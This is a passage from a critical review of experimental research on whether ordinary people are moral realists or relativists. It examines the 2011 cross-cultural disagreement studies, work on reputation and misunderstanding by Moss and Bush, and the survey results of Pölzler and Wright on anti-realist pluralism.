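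Moss and colleagues propose that a relativist answer signals tolerance of disagreement and an objectivist answer signals intolerance. In their first experiment, 210 American adults read how a man named John had supposedly answered a survey question about moral disagreement. In one version he said that there can be at most one correct answer, and in the other that each side can be correct by its own moral standards. People rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, as having a better moral character, and as a more desirable neighbour, friend or partner. A second experiment, in which 200 people rated both kinds of respondent, gave the same results, except that people now saw the objectivist as more serious about morality.

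In a third experiment, 440 people rated imaginary respondents who agreed or disagreed with them on issues drawn from a set of 44. Participants thought relativists had better character when the respondent disagreed with them, and objectivists when the respondent agreed. The preference for objectivists was strongest for father-daughter incest, racial discrimination and opening fire on a crowd.

If people can improve their reputation by calling two opposed opinions equally correct, some will do it without believing it, and researchers will mistake their politeness for a belief about truth. But in the 2011 surveys, Horace's act resembles the cases in which a relativist answer makes people look bad. Whoever read the students' questionnaires presumably also thought it wrong to kill an ugly child, so a student who wanted to impress that reader should have insisted that the Pentar was mistaken. To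 explain the drop, Moss and colleagues suggest that people tend to be more tolerant of distant cultures, because a foreign upbringing can excuse an opinion or because the disagreement feels less pressing. They didn't test this, since none of the respondents in these three experiments came from a distant culture.

Whether concern for reputation affects survey answers is also uncertain. In their fourth experiment, Moss and colleagues asked people to answer in the way that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, and the answers shifted to match. But in the fifth, telling people that such a person would evaluate them had no effect on their answers. Moss and colleagues say that they may have failed to make people care about their reputation, or that reputation may matter less than they thought. The 2011 researchers told students in Charleston to answer online, alone and in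 a quiet setting, and the drop from Sam to the Pentar still appeared. These students had little reason to try to impress anyone, though people may stay polite out of habit even in private.

People can also sound tolerant because they are only describing the two opinions. One participant in the second experiment by Sousa and colleagues wrote that each judge's opinion was correct according to the judge's own cultural values, and added, "Whether it is right or not is entirely different". A realist could give the same explanation. Participants gave such explanations more often for the Mamilon than for the American.

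To separate tolerance from relativism, researchers could first ask participants whether the Mamilons have a right to their opinion and whether outsiders should respect them, and only then ask whether the opinion is true. Participants who had already shown their tolerance would have less reason to show it again in their answer about truth. Researchers could also vary the group, since schools teach tolerance of tribes but rarely of violent extremists. The second judge would belong either to an isolated tribe or to an extremist movement at home whose values are just as alien to the participant.

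Sousa and colleagues did check whether people are willing to condemn a foreign practice. In their last two experiments, a Mamilon named Baako kills his healthy child for being unattractive, or stabs an innocent person, and his people see nothing wrong with it. An outsider says that the act is wrong anyway. In the first of these experiments, 88% of participants agreed with the outsider about each act. In the second, the outsider called the act "inherently wrong", independent of any prevailing cultural norms, and 92% agreed about the killing and 81% about the stabbing. Most participants were therefore willing to judge Mamilons. But the only other option was to call the outsider incorrect, which could look like defending child-killing, so politeness might have had more influence on a question with a milder alternative.

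### Why choose such terrible acts?

Extreme acts are a reasonable hard test of the 2011 hypothesis because the claim that people are uniformly moral realists should be most likely to hold there, whereas a relativist answer about abortion proves little. The researchers' milder stories, about the Red Cross robbery and the broken promise, fit this reasoning because they drew lower ratings than the killing and the stabbing, though from different students. If horror raises the ratings, the researchers made their hypothesis harder to support by choosing horrible acts.

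That argument assumes that horror raises the ratings equally for every judge, and it may not. The more terrible an act, the harder it is to believe that any sane person approves of it as described. Students who read that Sam approves of stabbing a passer-by may conclude that something is wrong with Sam. When they read that a Mamilon approves, they can look for an explanation in a culture they know nothing about, and may decide, for instance, that the victim must have agreed to it. Milder acts need less explaining, since it is easy to believe that someone somewhere thinks it fine to break a promise.

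In their second experiment, Sousa and colleagues tried to prevent such reinterpretation by specifying that the child was healthy and only physically unattractive, and that the victim was innocent and stabbed against their will. A clear majority of answers about the Mamilon were then objectivist. But the researchers had also shortened the descriptions and changed the question, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which change mattered. The obvious next step is to keep the 2011 question and descriptions and add only the words about health, innocence and consent.

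Strong feeling can also affect answers more directly if, as Pölzler fears, people use the answer options to condemn the act. The last experiment with Baako may have this problem. Participants rated how much injustice he caused, and these ratings correlated very highly (.74) with agreement that his act was inherently wrong. Sousa and colleagues take this as evidence that people regard harmful acts as objectively wrong when they seem unjust, and they note that ratings of the victim's pain predicted agreement poorly. But "he caused a lot of injustice" and "what he did was inherently wrong" are both ways of condemning Baako, so the correlation would be high even among people with no opinion about whether morality is objective.

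The same experiment included acts that seemed less unjust, such as killing a dying child with a contagious disease. Only 37% agreed that this was inherently wrong, compared with 92% for killing the healthy child. Many participants probably thought it wasn't wrong, which a realist can also think, so the difference doesn't show that people are relativists about mercy killing.

DeLapp and Kazez would fix the stories in opposite ways. DeLapp's example, a genocide, is realistic and horrifying, but people who defend a real genocide usually believe falsehoods about its victims, so a participant may blame the disagreement on those beliefs. Kazez's example, a coin toss, is mild and familiar but challenges realism less. Researchers could use both kinds of act, varying them from trivial to terrible and the judge from Sam to the Mamilon to the Pentar, and ask participants how angry each act makes them.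 Moss and colleagues chose their 44 issues to range from mild to severe, so these would be a good source of acts. If outrage distorts the answers, the drop in ratings from Sam to the Mamilon should change with how angry participants are. If outrage only makes participants more certain that someone must be wrong, the ratings for all three judges should rise together and the drop should stay about the same.

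## Do participants take the question to be about the nature of morality?

Better stories would not help much if participants misunderstood the question that followed. The 2011 study depended on students deciding whether two opposed moral judgments could both be true. Bush and Moss (2020) argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most people do not take questions like this one to be about the nature of morality, or at least not in the way researchers intend.

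They don't think better wording would easily solve the problem. In their experience, philosophy students often still muddle the relevant distinctions after weeks of teaching, and a survey participant gets a paragraph at most. People also have little practice with such questions. Someone may well have wondered whether Alex was wrong to make a rude remark about a colleague, which depends on what Alex said and to whom, but hardly anyone has wondered what makes judgments about rude remarks true. If a researcher's question could mean something familiar or something a participant has never thought about, the participant will probably assume the familiar meaning.

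### What the Princeton students had in mind

Goodwin and Darley had asked their students why they thought the other person disagreed with them, so they could discard the answers of anyone who hadn't imagined a real moral disagreement. They discarded 7 of 102. Bush went through 100 of the same explanations and counted as right any that put the disagreement down to different moral attitudes, such as "the other person may have different values than I do". By that standard, 41% were right, 44% were wrong and 15% were too unclear to classify.

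Many of the students who misunderstood the question assumed that the other person had a special case in mind. One, asked about firing a gun into a crowded street, suggested that the other person might be thinking of protecting people from a threat. Another thought that someone who approved of a bank robbery must know of "extreme circumstances" behind it. A student who thinks this way can say that neither person is mistaken without being a relativist, because the student assumes the two people have different robberies in mind. Other explanations were unclear. One was that the other person had "clearly misplaced his or her conscience", which could mean having bad moral beliefs or having good ones and ignoring them.

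The recount is a serious criticism of the Princeton study, but it doesn't show that most students misread the question, since 44% and 41% are nearly equal. To conclude that most did, Bush and Moss add other kinds of misreading that they think are also common. The percentages also come from Bush's coding alone, and a coder with a different standard could get different ones, as Goodwin and Darley did.

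The explanations may also be a poor guide to how students understood the question about mistakes. In both Princeton experiments, about two thirds or more of the answers were that the other person was surely mistaken. So if 44% of the explanations were wrong, some of the students who gave wrong explanations almost certainly still chose "surely mistaken". They may just have been guessing at a stranger's motives, which is what Goodwin and Darley had asked for.

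The 2011 stories leave less room for special cases, because students knew exactly why Horace killed his child. Students could still suspect that a Pentar had misunderstood the act, and Sousa and colleagues found that many people suspected this.

### "Both could be right" as "nobody knows"

Another misreading is to take the question to be about certainty. Beebe's surveys included factual claims whose truth nobody can check, such as whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. If two people disagree about this, one of them is mistaken, yet 45% of Beebe's American participants said that both could be correct. In later surveys, 48% of participants in Poland and 53% in both China and Ecuador said so. Among the Americans, 44% said the same about whether the number of stars is even, 61% about whether humans are the main cause of global warming, and 75% about whether exercise helps people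 lose weight, but only 8% about whether New York City is further north than Los Angeles.

It is unlikely that half of all Poles are relativists about Caesar's birthday. Bush and Moss suggest that many participants took "both could be correct" to mean that either person might be correct, for all anyone knows. Interviews by Wainryb and colleagues support this. They also asked children about a fact the children couldn't know, which was why a dog hadn't eaten its food. When the children explained why both answers could be right, 28% of the five-year-olds, 41% of the seven-year-olds and 66% of the nine-year-olds appealed to uncertainty. One child said that "there's no way to know for sure".

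This reading would also explain why people's answers follow public opinion so closely. Goodwin and Darley found a correlation of .84 between how objective people took a statement to be and how much agreement they thought there was about it. If nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, a participant feels sure of the answer and says a dissenter is mistaken. If people are divided over euthanasia, she feels less sure and says both sides could be right. Ayars and Nichols instead favor the view that people use agreement as evidence of objectivity. Bush and Moss reply that their own account fits the children's explanations better and also covers the case of Caesar's wine.

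Uncertainty about whether Horace did wrong doesn't explain the 2011 drop, however. Students were presumably as sure that he did wrong when a Pentar defended him as when Sam did, so uncertainty should have lowered all three ratings or none. Nearly everyone also gave the expected answer to the question about New York and Los Angeles, where the fact is plain.

### Does the word "objective" help?

Goodwin and Darley seem to have been right to avoid asking people outright whether they were objectivists. Fisher and colleagues, in other parts of their work on competitive and cooperative arguments, asked people directly whether there was "an objectively true answer" to a moral question. Bush and Moss tested how people understand such language by asking 57 American adults online to explain in their own words what it means for moral truth to be objective.

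Bush and Moss separately coded the 57 answers for whether they clearly referred to truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Bush initially accepted 7 but reduced this to 3 after comparing notes with Moss, who accepted none. In 23 answers (40%), people described something closer to the opposite. One wrote that "Moral truth is objective because everyone has different views". Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is a legitimate sense of the word but not the one philosophers have in mind.

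Questionnaires that list general statements about morality had similar problems. One statement was that no ethical principle is important enough to belong in every code of ethics. When people explained why they agreed or disagreed, they often discussed whether societies should put their rules in writing.

But defining a word is harder than using it. Many people who couldn't define "cause" can tell what caused a fire, and someone who can't explain "objective" may still have firm opinions on whether a Pentar can be right about Horace. The 2011 question didn't use the word "objective" anyway. In the first of the later experiments on tolerance by Moss and colleagues, including Bush, 95% of 210 participants correctly identified what John thought about moral disagreement. So people can tell the two positions apart when someone else states them, although they could have passed this check just by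 matching words.

### The helicopter scores

The factual disagreements in the 2011 study were supposed to have obvious answers. A student who understood the question and paid attention should have circled 7, or at least 6, when a Mamilon claimed that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter or that pasta grows on trees. But the average was 5.5 in Study 5 and 4.67 in Study 6, where the question contained the word "incorrect".

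Many participants clearly had trouble with the question, even when it was about factual claims. If everyone who understood it circled 7 and everyone else answered at random, averaging 4, then half of the students in Study 5 and 78% of those in Study 6 answered at random. Some people never circle the end of a scale, so it may be fairer to assume that those who understood circled 6. Even then, a quarter of the first group and two thirds of the second answered at random. The Study 6 mean of 4.67 is rough, since only about 22 students rated the factual claims, but Khoo and Knobe's online participants also averaged only 5.2 for the helicopter.

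The philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Eddy Nahmias answered this objection in 2007 by arguing that a statistically significant result makes it unlikely that most participants were confused, because they would all have had to "mess up" in much the same way. The argument is sound for random errors, which only make the drop in scores from Sam to the Pentar look smaller. If half of the New York students had answered at random, the others would need to have averaged 6.8 for Sam, 4.8 for the Mamilon and 2.4 for the Pentar to produce the published averages of 5.4, 4.4 and 3.2. Their drop would be 4.4 points, twice the reported one. Students who read the scale upside down would also flatten the differences.

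Random answers can't explain the contrast between factual and moral disagreements either. In Study 5, their averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint. In Study 6, if 78% of participants had answered at random, the moral average would be expected to be at least 3.3, even if everyone else had circled 1. The actual average was 2.93. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance, but it makes it unlikely that carelessness alone brought the factual score down to 4.67.

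However, Moss (2017) replies to Nadelhoffer and Nahmias in *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods* that participants may well misunderstand the question in much the same way, rather than at random. If most of them think the researchers want to know whether reasonable people could disagree, their answers will form a clear pattern that has little to do with relativism. Bush and Moss add that successful replications don't rule this out, because a question that people misunderstand can produce the same result every time.

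Sarkissian and colleagues tried to rule out the reading about reasonableness in Study 6, where students responded differently to a statement about incorrectness and one about good reasons. Moss objects that this shows only that the students understood the two statements differently, and that they could have misunderstood one or both, as their odd answers about good reasons suggest.

Moss is right that the control can't show that students understood "incorrect" properly, but the scores make it unlikely that many of them took it to mean "unreasonable". Students gave the statement about good reason an average of 3.0 for the factual disagreements and 4.4 for the moral ones. If those who misread "incorrect" scored it the same way, 58% of the students would have had to misread it to bring its factual average down from 7 to 4.67. The moral average would then have been about 3.0 even if all the other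 students had circled 1, the most relativist answer. The observed average was 2.93, so this explanation would require nearly everyone who understood the question to give the most relativist answer about a man who robs the Red Cross.

A misreading could have produced the 2011 results only if it becomes more common as the judge becomes more foreign and affects moral claims more than factual ones. Doubt about whether the judge understood the act meets both conditions, but by Sousa and colleagues' estimate it accounts for only about a quarter of the drop to the Pentar. Participants may also have taken a judge to be "right" if he accurately reports his own people's rules, a reading that makes sense for a moral claim but not for a claim about helicopters. This reading also makes the Rococar results hard to interpret.

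### Interviews instead of questionnaires

Moss proposes that researchers talk to people instead. Goodwin and Darley, and others after them, asked participants for a short written explanation and excluded those who had obviously misunderstood. Moss points out that such comments can reveal a misunderstanding but can't rule one out. Suppose a student writes that one person must be mistaken because "there is only one moral truth, stealing is always wrong". This sounds like realism, but she could just be condemning theft, or be a cultural relativist who is thinking only of her own society. Similarly, someone who writes that an issue is "up to the person" may mean that it has no true answer, or only that nobody has settled it and people must use their judgment.

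The interviews Moss has in mind can last up to an hour, with some questions prepared and the rest improvised. The researcher might ask people for their own examples of moral disagreements and how they would respond if they came across one. If someone says that both sides could be right, the researcher can ask what he means by "right", and he can ask her what she means by "mistaken". She can then tell him how she understands his view and ask whether she has understood him correctly. Moss wants researchers to publish long quotations along with their reasons for interpreting them as they do, so that readers can disagree with the interpretations.

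An interviewer risks teaching people the distinctions she is trying to find in their thinking. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen had recommended a kind of Socratic dialogue in which the philosopher points out problems with people's answers until they reach a considered view. Moss rejects this because the aim is to learn how people think now, and recommends open questions with as little steering as possible. But Moss admits that some people will wander off the subject unless the interviewer asks more leading questions, so the risk remains.

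Hour-long interviews are also expensive, so a study will usually include few of them. This is a particular problem for the 2011 study, because detecting a one-point drop between Sam and the Mamilon takes large groups. Researchers could combine the two methods by repeating the 2011 experiment with several hundred people and interviewing perhaps thirty of them straight after they circled their answers, asking each what it would take for the Pentar to be wrong. In 2017 Moss knew of no published study of ordinary metaethics that used such interviews.

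### Is there a view to find?

Interviewers could also find that a person has no view, which no questionnaire with fixed answers can record. Even specialists don't always fit the standard options. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 17.3% chose "other" when asked whether moral judgments can be true or false. When asked whether moral judgments necessarily motivate people, 35.3% chose "other" and 14.8% said they weren't familiar enough with the issue to answer. Moss thinks this should lower our expectations of non-specialists.

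This idea is central to Bush's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories: The Indeterminacy of Folk Metaethics*. He also explained it in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics* (2023). He suspects that survey answers vary so much because "people aren't really any of these things", not because some people are realists and others relativists, or because individuals switch between the two. He credits Gill with the thought that ordinary moral talk may sometimes commit speakers to no particular theory. Gill also thought that such talk might fit realism on some occasions and anti-realism on others, whereas Bush suspects that for the most part it fits neither.

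Bush's analogy is a conversation about a barbecue. Alex thinks it might rain at the weekend, and Sam replies that it either will or won't, so they should take the chance. Physicists have rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, and on one of them it might rain in one branch of the universe and stay dry in another. It would be absurd to ask which interpretation Alex and Sam accept, even implicitly, because nothing in their plans depends on it. Bush thinks "murder is wrong" is equally neutral between philosophers' theories of morality.

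The analogy with quantum mechanics probably overstates the case. People planning a barbecue don't say anything resembling the many-worlds interpretation, but people arguing about morality do say "that's just your opinion" and "who are we to judge them?". These remarks are vague, but they are about the nature of morality. People can also follow rules they have no theory about. English speakers use "here" correctly without having considered how its reference depends on the speaker. Showing that people have no implicit commitment would therefore require evidence that their use of moral words follows no stable pattern of the relevant kind. Their inability to explain "objective" would not be enough.

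There are then three possibilities, and they lead to different expectations about the 2011 study.

| Possibility | Ratings for Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar | Effect of the order in Charleston | Answers to follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hold a view and the task misses it | Fall only because people misread the question more often when the judge is foreign; the drop disappears once researchers prevent this | None on people who understand the question | Fit one view, whoever the judge is |
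| People form a view when asked | Fall because the description of the judge is part of what people have to go on | Starting with the Pentar lowers the rating for Sam | Fit together on the day, but may change a month later |
| People have no view | Fall only if something else, such as politeness or disapproval, varies with the judge | Depends on what else is influencing the answers | Often conflict |

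The data rule out the simplest version of the idea that people have no view about moral truth, which is that they guess. If the students had guessed, the three averages would have been near 4, and those who gave Horace a high rating wouldn't nearly always have given Dylan one too. But someone with no view might still consistently circle a low number out of reluctance to criticise Pentars, so the orderly drop in the averages doesn't refute Bush.

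Goodwin and Darley's two questions about each statement provide a better test, because someone with a view should answer them consistently. In the first experiment, the answers matched in 60 of the 88 clearly comparable responses (68%), compared with 59% expected by chance. In the second, after Goodwin and Darley had reworded the question about truth, the answers matched in 128 of 144 (89%), compared with 68% expected by chance. Better wording would not be expected to make the answers so much more consistent if they were arbitrary. The improvement might still come from something other than a metaethical view, since a student who simply feels sure about bank robbery would also say both that there is a correct answer and that the other person is mistaken. A view that the student formed a minute earlier would produce the same match.

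Choosing between the other two possibilities is harder. Objectivist answers became much more common when Sousa and colleagues made it clear that the Pentar understood the harm, as one would expect if many people hold a realist or universalist view that the 2011 task partly missed. The Charleston results broken down by order, which are unpublished, would help. It would also help to question the same students again weeks later, which the 2011 researchers didn't do, to see whether they kept the views they had expressed.

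Bush and Moss's criticism helps defenders of the uniform realism claim only if people hold a view that the task misses. If people make up their minds on the spot, or have no view, morality doesn't seem objective to them in the settled way that the presumptive argument requires. A realist who welcomes the finding that surveys are unreliable therefore still needs other evidence that ordinary people are realists.

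Bush and Moss don't conclude that the research is pointless, even if nobody can measure metaethical beliefs. People who can't distinguish objective truth from universal truth may still sense that some moral questions are more like whether the earth is flat, and others more like whether chocolate is tasty. On that modest reading, the students in the 2011 study saw a disagreement about Horace as less like a dispute over the shape of the earth when it was with a Pentar than when it was with Sam.

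## What do people say when the options are spelled out?

To find out whether people who say the Pentar is mistaken are realists, researchers have to ask them what makes a moral judgment correct. Jennifer Cole Wright did this in *The Fact and Function of Meta-Ethical Pluralism* (2018), after Beebe and Pölzler criticised the questions she and others had been using.

Wright's participants considered disagreements between themselves and another person about acts such as theft, adultery, selling children on the internet and helping those in need. Wright offered them three answers, which Beebe reprints. The first was that the other person is correct, because each individual's beliefs or feelings determine whether the act is right. The second was that it depends on the community that person lives in. The third was that the person is mistaken, because something about the act makes it right or wrong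 "regardless of what that person or other people think or feel about it". Beebe considers this the clearest direct measure of folk objectivism in print. In a second task, participants read a paragraph about relative and non-relative terms, then said whether only one of two opposed statements would be correct, or whether both could be, depending on who made them and in what context.

On the first task, 78% of participants gave the objectivist answer about some issues but not others. On the second, 85% gave some "only one" answers and some "both" answers. On both tasks, objectivist answers were more common for wrongdoing than for good deeds.

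Someone counts as mixed if even one answer differs from the rest, so carelessness inflates these figures. If the seven issues Beebe lists were the only ones, and everyone were a realist who mistakenly gave a non-realist answer 5% of the time, 30% would still look mixed. To reach 78%, they would have to make that mistake about one time in five. That rate is high but not absurd, given how people answered the questions about pasta and helicopters.

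The first task also has a fault that Pölzler had already found in Nichols's questions. The first answer begins with the claim that the act would be morally acceptable for the other person, so participants horrified by the sale of children may have picked the third answer just to condemn the sale. This could help explain why participants gave more objectivist answers about wrongdoing. The other person also both judges the act and would perform it, so the second answer suits agent relativists and appraiser relativists equally well.

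### Six positions and a lesson

Error theorists and noncognitivists still had no answer option of their own. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to include an option for every main position. They surveyed 98 online workers and 74 students at the College of Charleston. Participants took 45 minutes on average.

In the survey, the researchers taught participants the difference between normative sentences, which express moral judgments (such as "Eating meat is morally wrong"), and metaethical sentences, which make claims about the nature of morality. They asked participants to "bracket" their own moral views, because it didn't matter for this study whether participants thought breaking promises was wrong. Participants then answered a question about the lesson and sorted 14 sentences into the two kinds. Anyone who made a mistake got the explanation again and a second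 try.

Pölzler and Wright excluded 55 of the 172 people (32%) for failing attention checks, rushing, doing badly on the comprehension checks or copying their written explanations from sources such as Wikipedia. Among the 117 who remained, 97% answered the question about the lesson correctly on the first attempt. Sorting the sentences was harder. Only 35% of the students got all 14 right the first time, compared with 69% of the online workers.

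Four of the tasks about morality in general asked people to choose among positions. In the theory task, participants chose among six short statements of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. In the comparison task, they chose whether morality was most like science or mathematics, religion, social conventions, personal taste, superstition or exclamations. In the metaphor task, they chose whether moral facts are "discovered", "divine commandments", "cultural inventions", "individual inventions" or "illusions".

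The disagreement task followed Pölzler's recommendation. Participants read about two people from the same culture who judge the same situation differently, and could say that one is right, that both are right, that both are wrong, or that neither is right or wrong. Anyone who chose the first answer then read about two people from different cultures, each holding the dominant view in their own culture. Those who now said that both were right counted as cultural relativists. The rest read a third scenario, in which God had given the two people different commands. Their answers separated secular realists from theist realists, who think that moral facts depend on God's will.

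The table gives the share of answers for each position in these four tasks. The last row shows the shares expected from random answering, assuming the follow-up scenarios offered the same four answers as the first.

| Position | Theory | Comparison | Metaphor | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular realism | 20% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| Theist realism | 12% | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| Cultural relativism | 27% | 46% | 53% | 19% |
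| Individual subjectivism | 7% | 28% | 19% | 47% |
| Error theory | 4% | 3% | 4% (with noncognitivism) | 5% |
| Noncognitivism | 30% | 3% | | 23% |
| All anti-realist answers | 68% | 79% | 76% | 86% |
| Anti-realist answers expected from random choice | 67% | 67% | 60% | 94% |

(The positions in the disagreement column add up to 108%, so at least one of the published figures there must be wrong.)

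Participants also answered the disagreement task about particular sentences, for example that Martin Luther King was a righteous man, or that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Each participant saw only the sentences they had classed as moral. Here 88% of the answers were anti-realist, compared with an average of 77% in the four general tasks. Individual subjectivism was the most common position (42%), followed by cultural relativism (24%).

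No participant was consistently realist. Half (59 of 117) were consistently anti-realist, meaning that they gave only anti-realist answers to the general tasks and at least 90% anti-realist answers about the particular sentences. Pölzler and Wright conclude that most people neither believe in objective moral truth nor switch between realism and anti-realism. They call this pattern anti-realist pluralism, in which people deny objective truth about most or all moral issues but take moral truth to depend partly on their own beliefs and partly on their culture's. The survey couldn't determine whether people think that some moral claims depend on the individual and others on the culture, or that every claim depends on both.

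These figures count the theist answers as realist. In their review of the field, Pölzler and Wright classify those answers as non-objectivist, which raises the anti-realist share to 87% in the general tasks and 92% in the particular ones.

### What the percentages are worth

Random choice would also produce high anti-realist shares, as the last row of the table shows. In the general tasks, it would produce 72% anti-realist answers on average, compared with the 77% that participants gave. For the particular sentences, it would produce 94%, which is more than participants gave. To count as a realist in the disagreement task, a person had to choose "one is right" twice in a row, which a bored or confused person would rarely do.

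Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that the answer options were unevenly distributed between the two sides, and they relied on the checks and on written explanations to screen out careless answers. The participants were clearly not picking at random. More than half said that moral facts are cultural inventions, and half gave consistently anti-realist answers, where random answering would have produced about a fifth in each case. People with stronger religious beliefs gave more realist answers (a correlation of about .3). In a separate study, the same disagreement task drew mostly realist answers about scientific statements. Still, because the options were unbalanced, the figure of 88% anti-realist can't be read the way it could be if the question had been balanced.

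The rebuilt disagreement task has another problem, which the researchers don't discuss. Participants did the task for as many as ten sentences, and each time they chose "one is right" they got one or two further scenarios. Someone 30 minutes into the survey could learn that the other three answers were quicker.

The results for two sentences are strange enough to suggest confusion. Only 2% of answers about racial discrimination in hiring and none about adultery out of boredom were realist, compared with 28% about violently punishing one's children and 25% about overpricing drugs that sick people need. The discrimination and adultery sentences were the ones that Pölzler and Wright had worded to defend the act, with discrimination described as "not wrong" and the adultery as "morally permissible". In their model disagreement, the second person says it is not the case that the first person's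 sentence is true. For discrimination, the second person therefore thinks it is not the case that discriminating is not wrong.

The table also shows that the same 117 people answered very differently from task to task. In the disagreement task, 47% of answers were individual subjectivist, which was worded as "both people are right" with a short reason in brackets. In the theory task only 7% were, and there the statement included the consequence that an action is wrong only if you yourself believe it is. Evidently many people who say that both sides are right don't accept the theory that Pölzler and Wright attach to that answer, at least when they see what it implies. Noncognitivism ranged from 3% to 30% across the tasks. Only 18 of the 117 participants chose the same position in all four general tasks. That is far more than chance would produce, but it means the tasks can't identify a single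 position for most people.

Secular realism was unpopular in every task. It reached 20% at most, in the task that stated it most fully.

### Does the drop from 2011 reappear?

The follow-up scenario about two cultures amounts to a version of the 2011 experiment with no warriors or aliens.

To test their own method, Pölzler and Wright recounted the answers the old way, treating every "one is right" answer about people from the same culture as realist. The realist share rose from 13% to 35% for morality in general, and from 11% to 40% for the particular sentences. About seven in ten of the "one is right" answers about particular sentences disappeared when the disagreement was between people from different cultures. As in Charleston in 2011, participants saw both cases. This is good evidence that the 2011 drop didn't depend on pentagons, though the design made it rather easy to change answers.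 The text of the first answer had already mentioned that a culture's dominant beliefs might be what makes one person right, and the next scenario varied the culture.

In 2011, students on average agreed that either Sam or the classmate must be wrong, but in the new survey people rejected the corresponding answer 60% of the time even when the two people shared a culture. Pölzler and Wright attribute their low realist share mainly to having separated cultural relativists from realists. This separation explains the fall from 40% to 11%, but not why the figure was only 40% before it, since participants gave that answer before any mention of a second culture. Pölzler and Wright accept that other things may have contributed, including the survey's lack of extreme acts such as murder or rape, the long preparation, and the kind of person who completes it.

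Pölzler and Wright's account also differs from that of Sarkissian and colleagues, who thought that unfamiliar perspectives move people towards relativism. If most people are anti-realists throughout, those who change their answer between the two scenarios are applying a relativism they already had, and we would expect many consistent cultural relativists. Only 7 of the 117 participants were consistent cultural relativists in the general tasks, and only 3 were for the particular sentences.

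### Progress, knowledge and error

People could reject objective truth when a researcher asks about it and still rely on it elsewhere, for example when they say that abolishing slavery was progress. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, list five beliefs that philosophers have taken as signs of ordinary objectivism: that moral truth is independent of attitudes, that only one side of a disagreement can be correct, and that moral progress, moral knowledge and moral mistakes are possible. Earlier studies had covered the first two, so they measured the other three.

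The question about progress had three possible answers: there can be progress in the sense of "discovering the objective truth about this question", there can be progress only from the perspective of particular cultures or individuals, or there can't be any. Only the first counted as realist, because a relativist can also believe in progress by the standards of a culture. The questions about knowledge and error worked the same way. The participants were 409 online workers, each of whom judged either whole domains, such as morality and science, or 18 particular statements. A second study put the questions to 99 philosophers and philosophy students, with "other" as a fourth answer. The table shows the share of objectivist answers, and each range covers the questions about progress, knowledge and error.

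| Domain | Online workers, in general | Online workers, particular statements | Philosophers, in general | Philosophers, particular statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 45–48% | 28–34% | 42–51% | 30–34% |
| Social conventions | 48–54% | 28–33% | 26–40% | 19–21% |
| Personal preferences | 43–50% | 23–25% | 29–33% | 15–17% |
| Science | 78–84% | 46–68% | 77–87% | 79–90% |

Pölzler and colleagues conclude that people mostly don't believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error, and that they treat morality about like convention and taste. For the online workers, this is hard to accept at face value. The scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami and that the formula for water is H2O, yet only 46% of the workers' answers were that someone could be objectively mistaken about these. Choosing at random among the three possible answers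 would give 33%, which is about the workers' rate for particular moral statements. They were paid $0.80 for a task that, in the longer version, involved 54 judgments.

The researchers reply that other studies have also found many people who don't treat scientific claims as objective. But people may misread the questions in those studies in the same way, for instance by answering that nobody could get the shape of the earth wrong.

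The philosophers' answers are more informative because they differ between domains. Philosophers gave objectivist answers about particular scientific statements 79–90% of the time, and about preferences 15–17% of the time. For morality the figure was about a third, significantly higher than for conventions or preferences. The researchers chose philosophers as stand-ins for ordinary people who have reflected, so that the survey itself didn't have to teach anyone. But philosophers have had years of teaching. The researchers asked them to ignore their theories and report the commitments that guide them in ordinary circumstances, and there is no way to check whether they did.

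*Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measure* suggests that the beliefs on this list don't form one attitude. People rated twenty statements about ethics, and the ratings fell into three groups, which the paper calls Independent Truth, Universal Truth and Divine Truth. People who scored high on Universal Truth wanted to treat those who break norms more harshly, and people who scored high on Independent Truth wanted to treat them less harshly. If that is right, a question that doesn't separate universalists from realists combines two groups who differ in how punitive they are as well as in what they believe.

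Nearly all the lay participants in the surveys with spelled-out options were Americans. The philosophers were more mixed, including 13 Austrians, 12 Croatians and 9 Chinese, but they are hardly representative of those populations. In *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective*, Beebe and his colleagues found very similar patterns of answers in China, Poland and Ecuador, but they used the old two-answer question, so their results don't show whether a Chinese or Ecuadorian participant would choose cultural relativism, realism or something else from a longer list.

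### Do the instructions create the answers?

Longer explanations reduce misunderstanding, but they may also give people ideas they didn't have before. The realist David Brink wrote that his appeal to common sense was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". He was appealing to the assumptions behind the way people think and argue about morality. A realist can say that people who take a 45-minute survey with a lesson, a vocabulary test and six theories to choose from are reporting what they have just worked out.

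Pölzler and Wright asked participants to set aside their own moral views, so that moral condemnation would not be mistaken for realism. The instruction could also hide realism. A realist who is certain that discrimination is wrong has a reason to think that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Without that certainty, two people who disagree look much more alike, and it becomes natural to say that both are right.

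Pölzler and Wright reply to the realist that, without some explanation, people may have no definite view about moral objectivity, or researchers may have no way of finding it, because people so easily mistake the question for one about what is right or wrong. In a further study they removed the bracketed reasons from the answer options in the disagreement task, and most responses were still anti-realist. The reasons therefore probably did not produce the result, though the study didn't test the effect of the lesson. They also point out that philosophers have offered little evidence for a hidden realism beyond a few contested thought experiments. Pölzler and colleagues add that studies using brain imaging and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas, also found that people's beliefs varied but leaned against objectivism.

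The first of these answers weakens Pölzler and Wright's own suggestion that common opinion, if it creates a presumption at all, now favours anti-realism. The views of people who had no definite opinion before the lesson create no presumption for either side.

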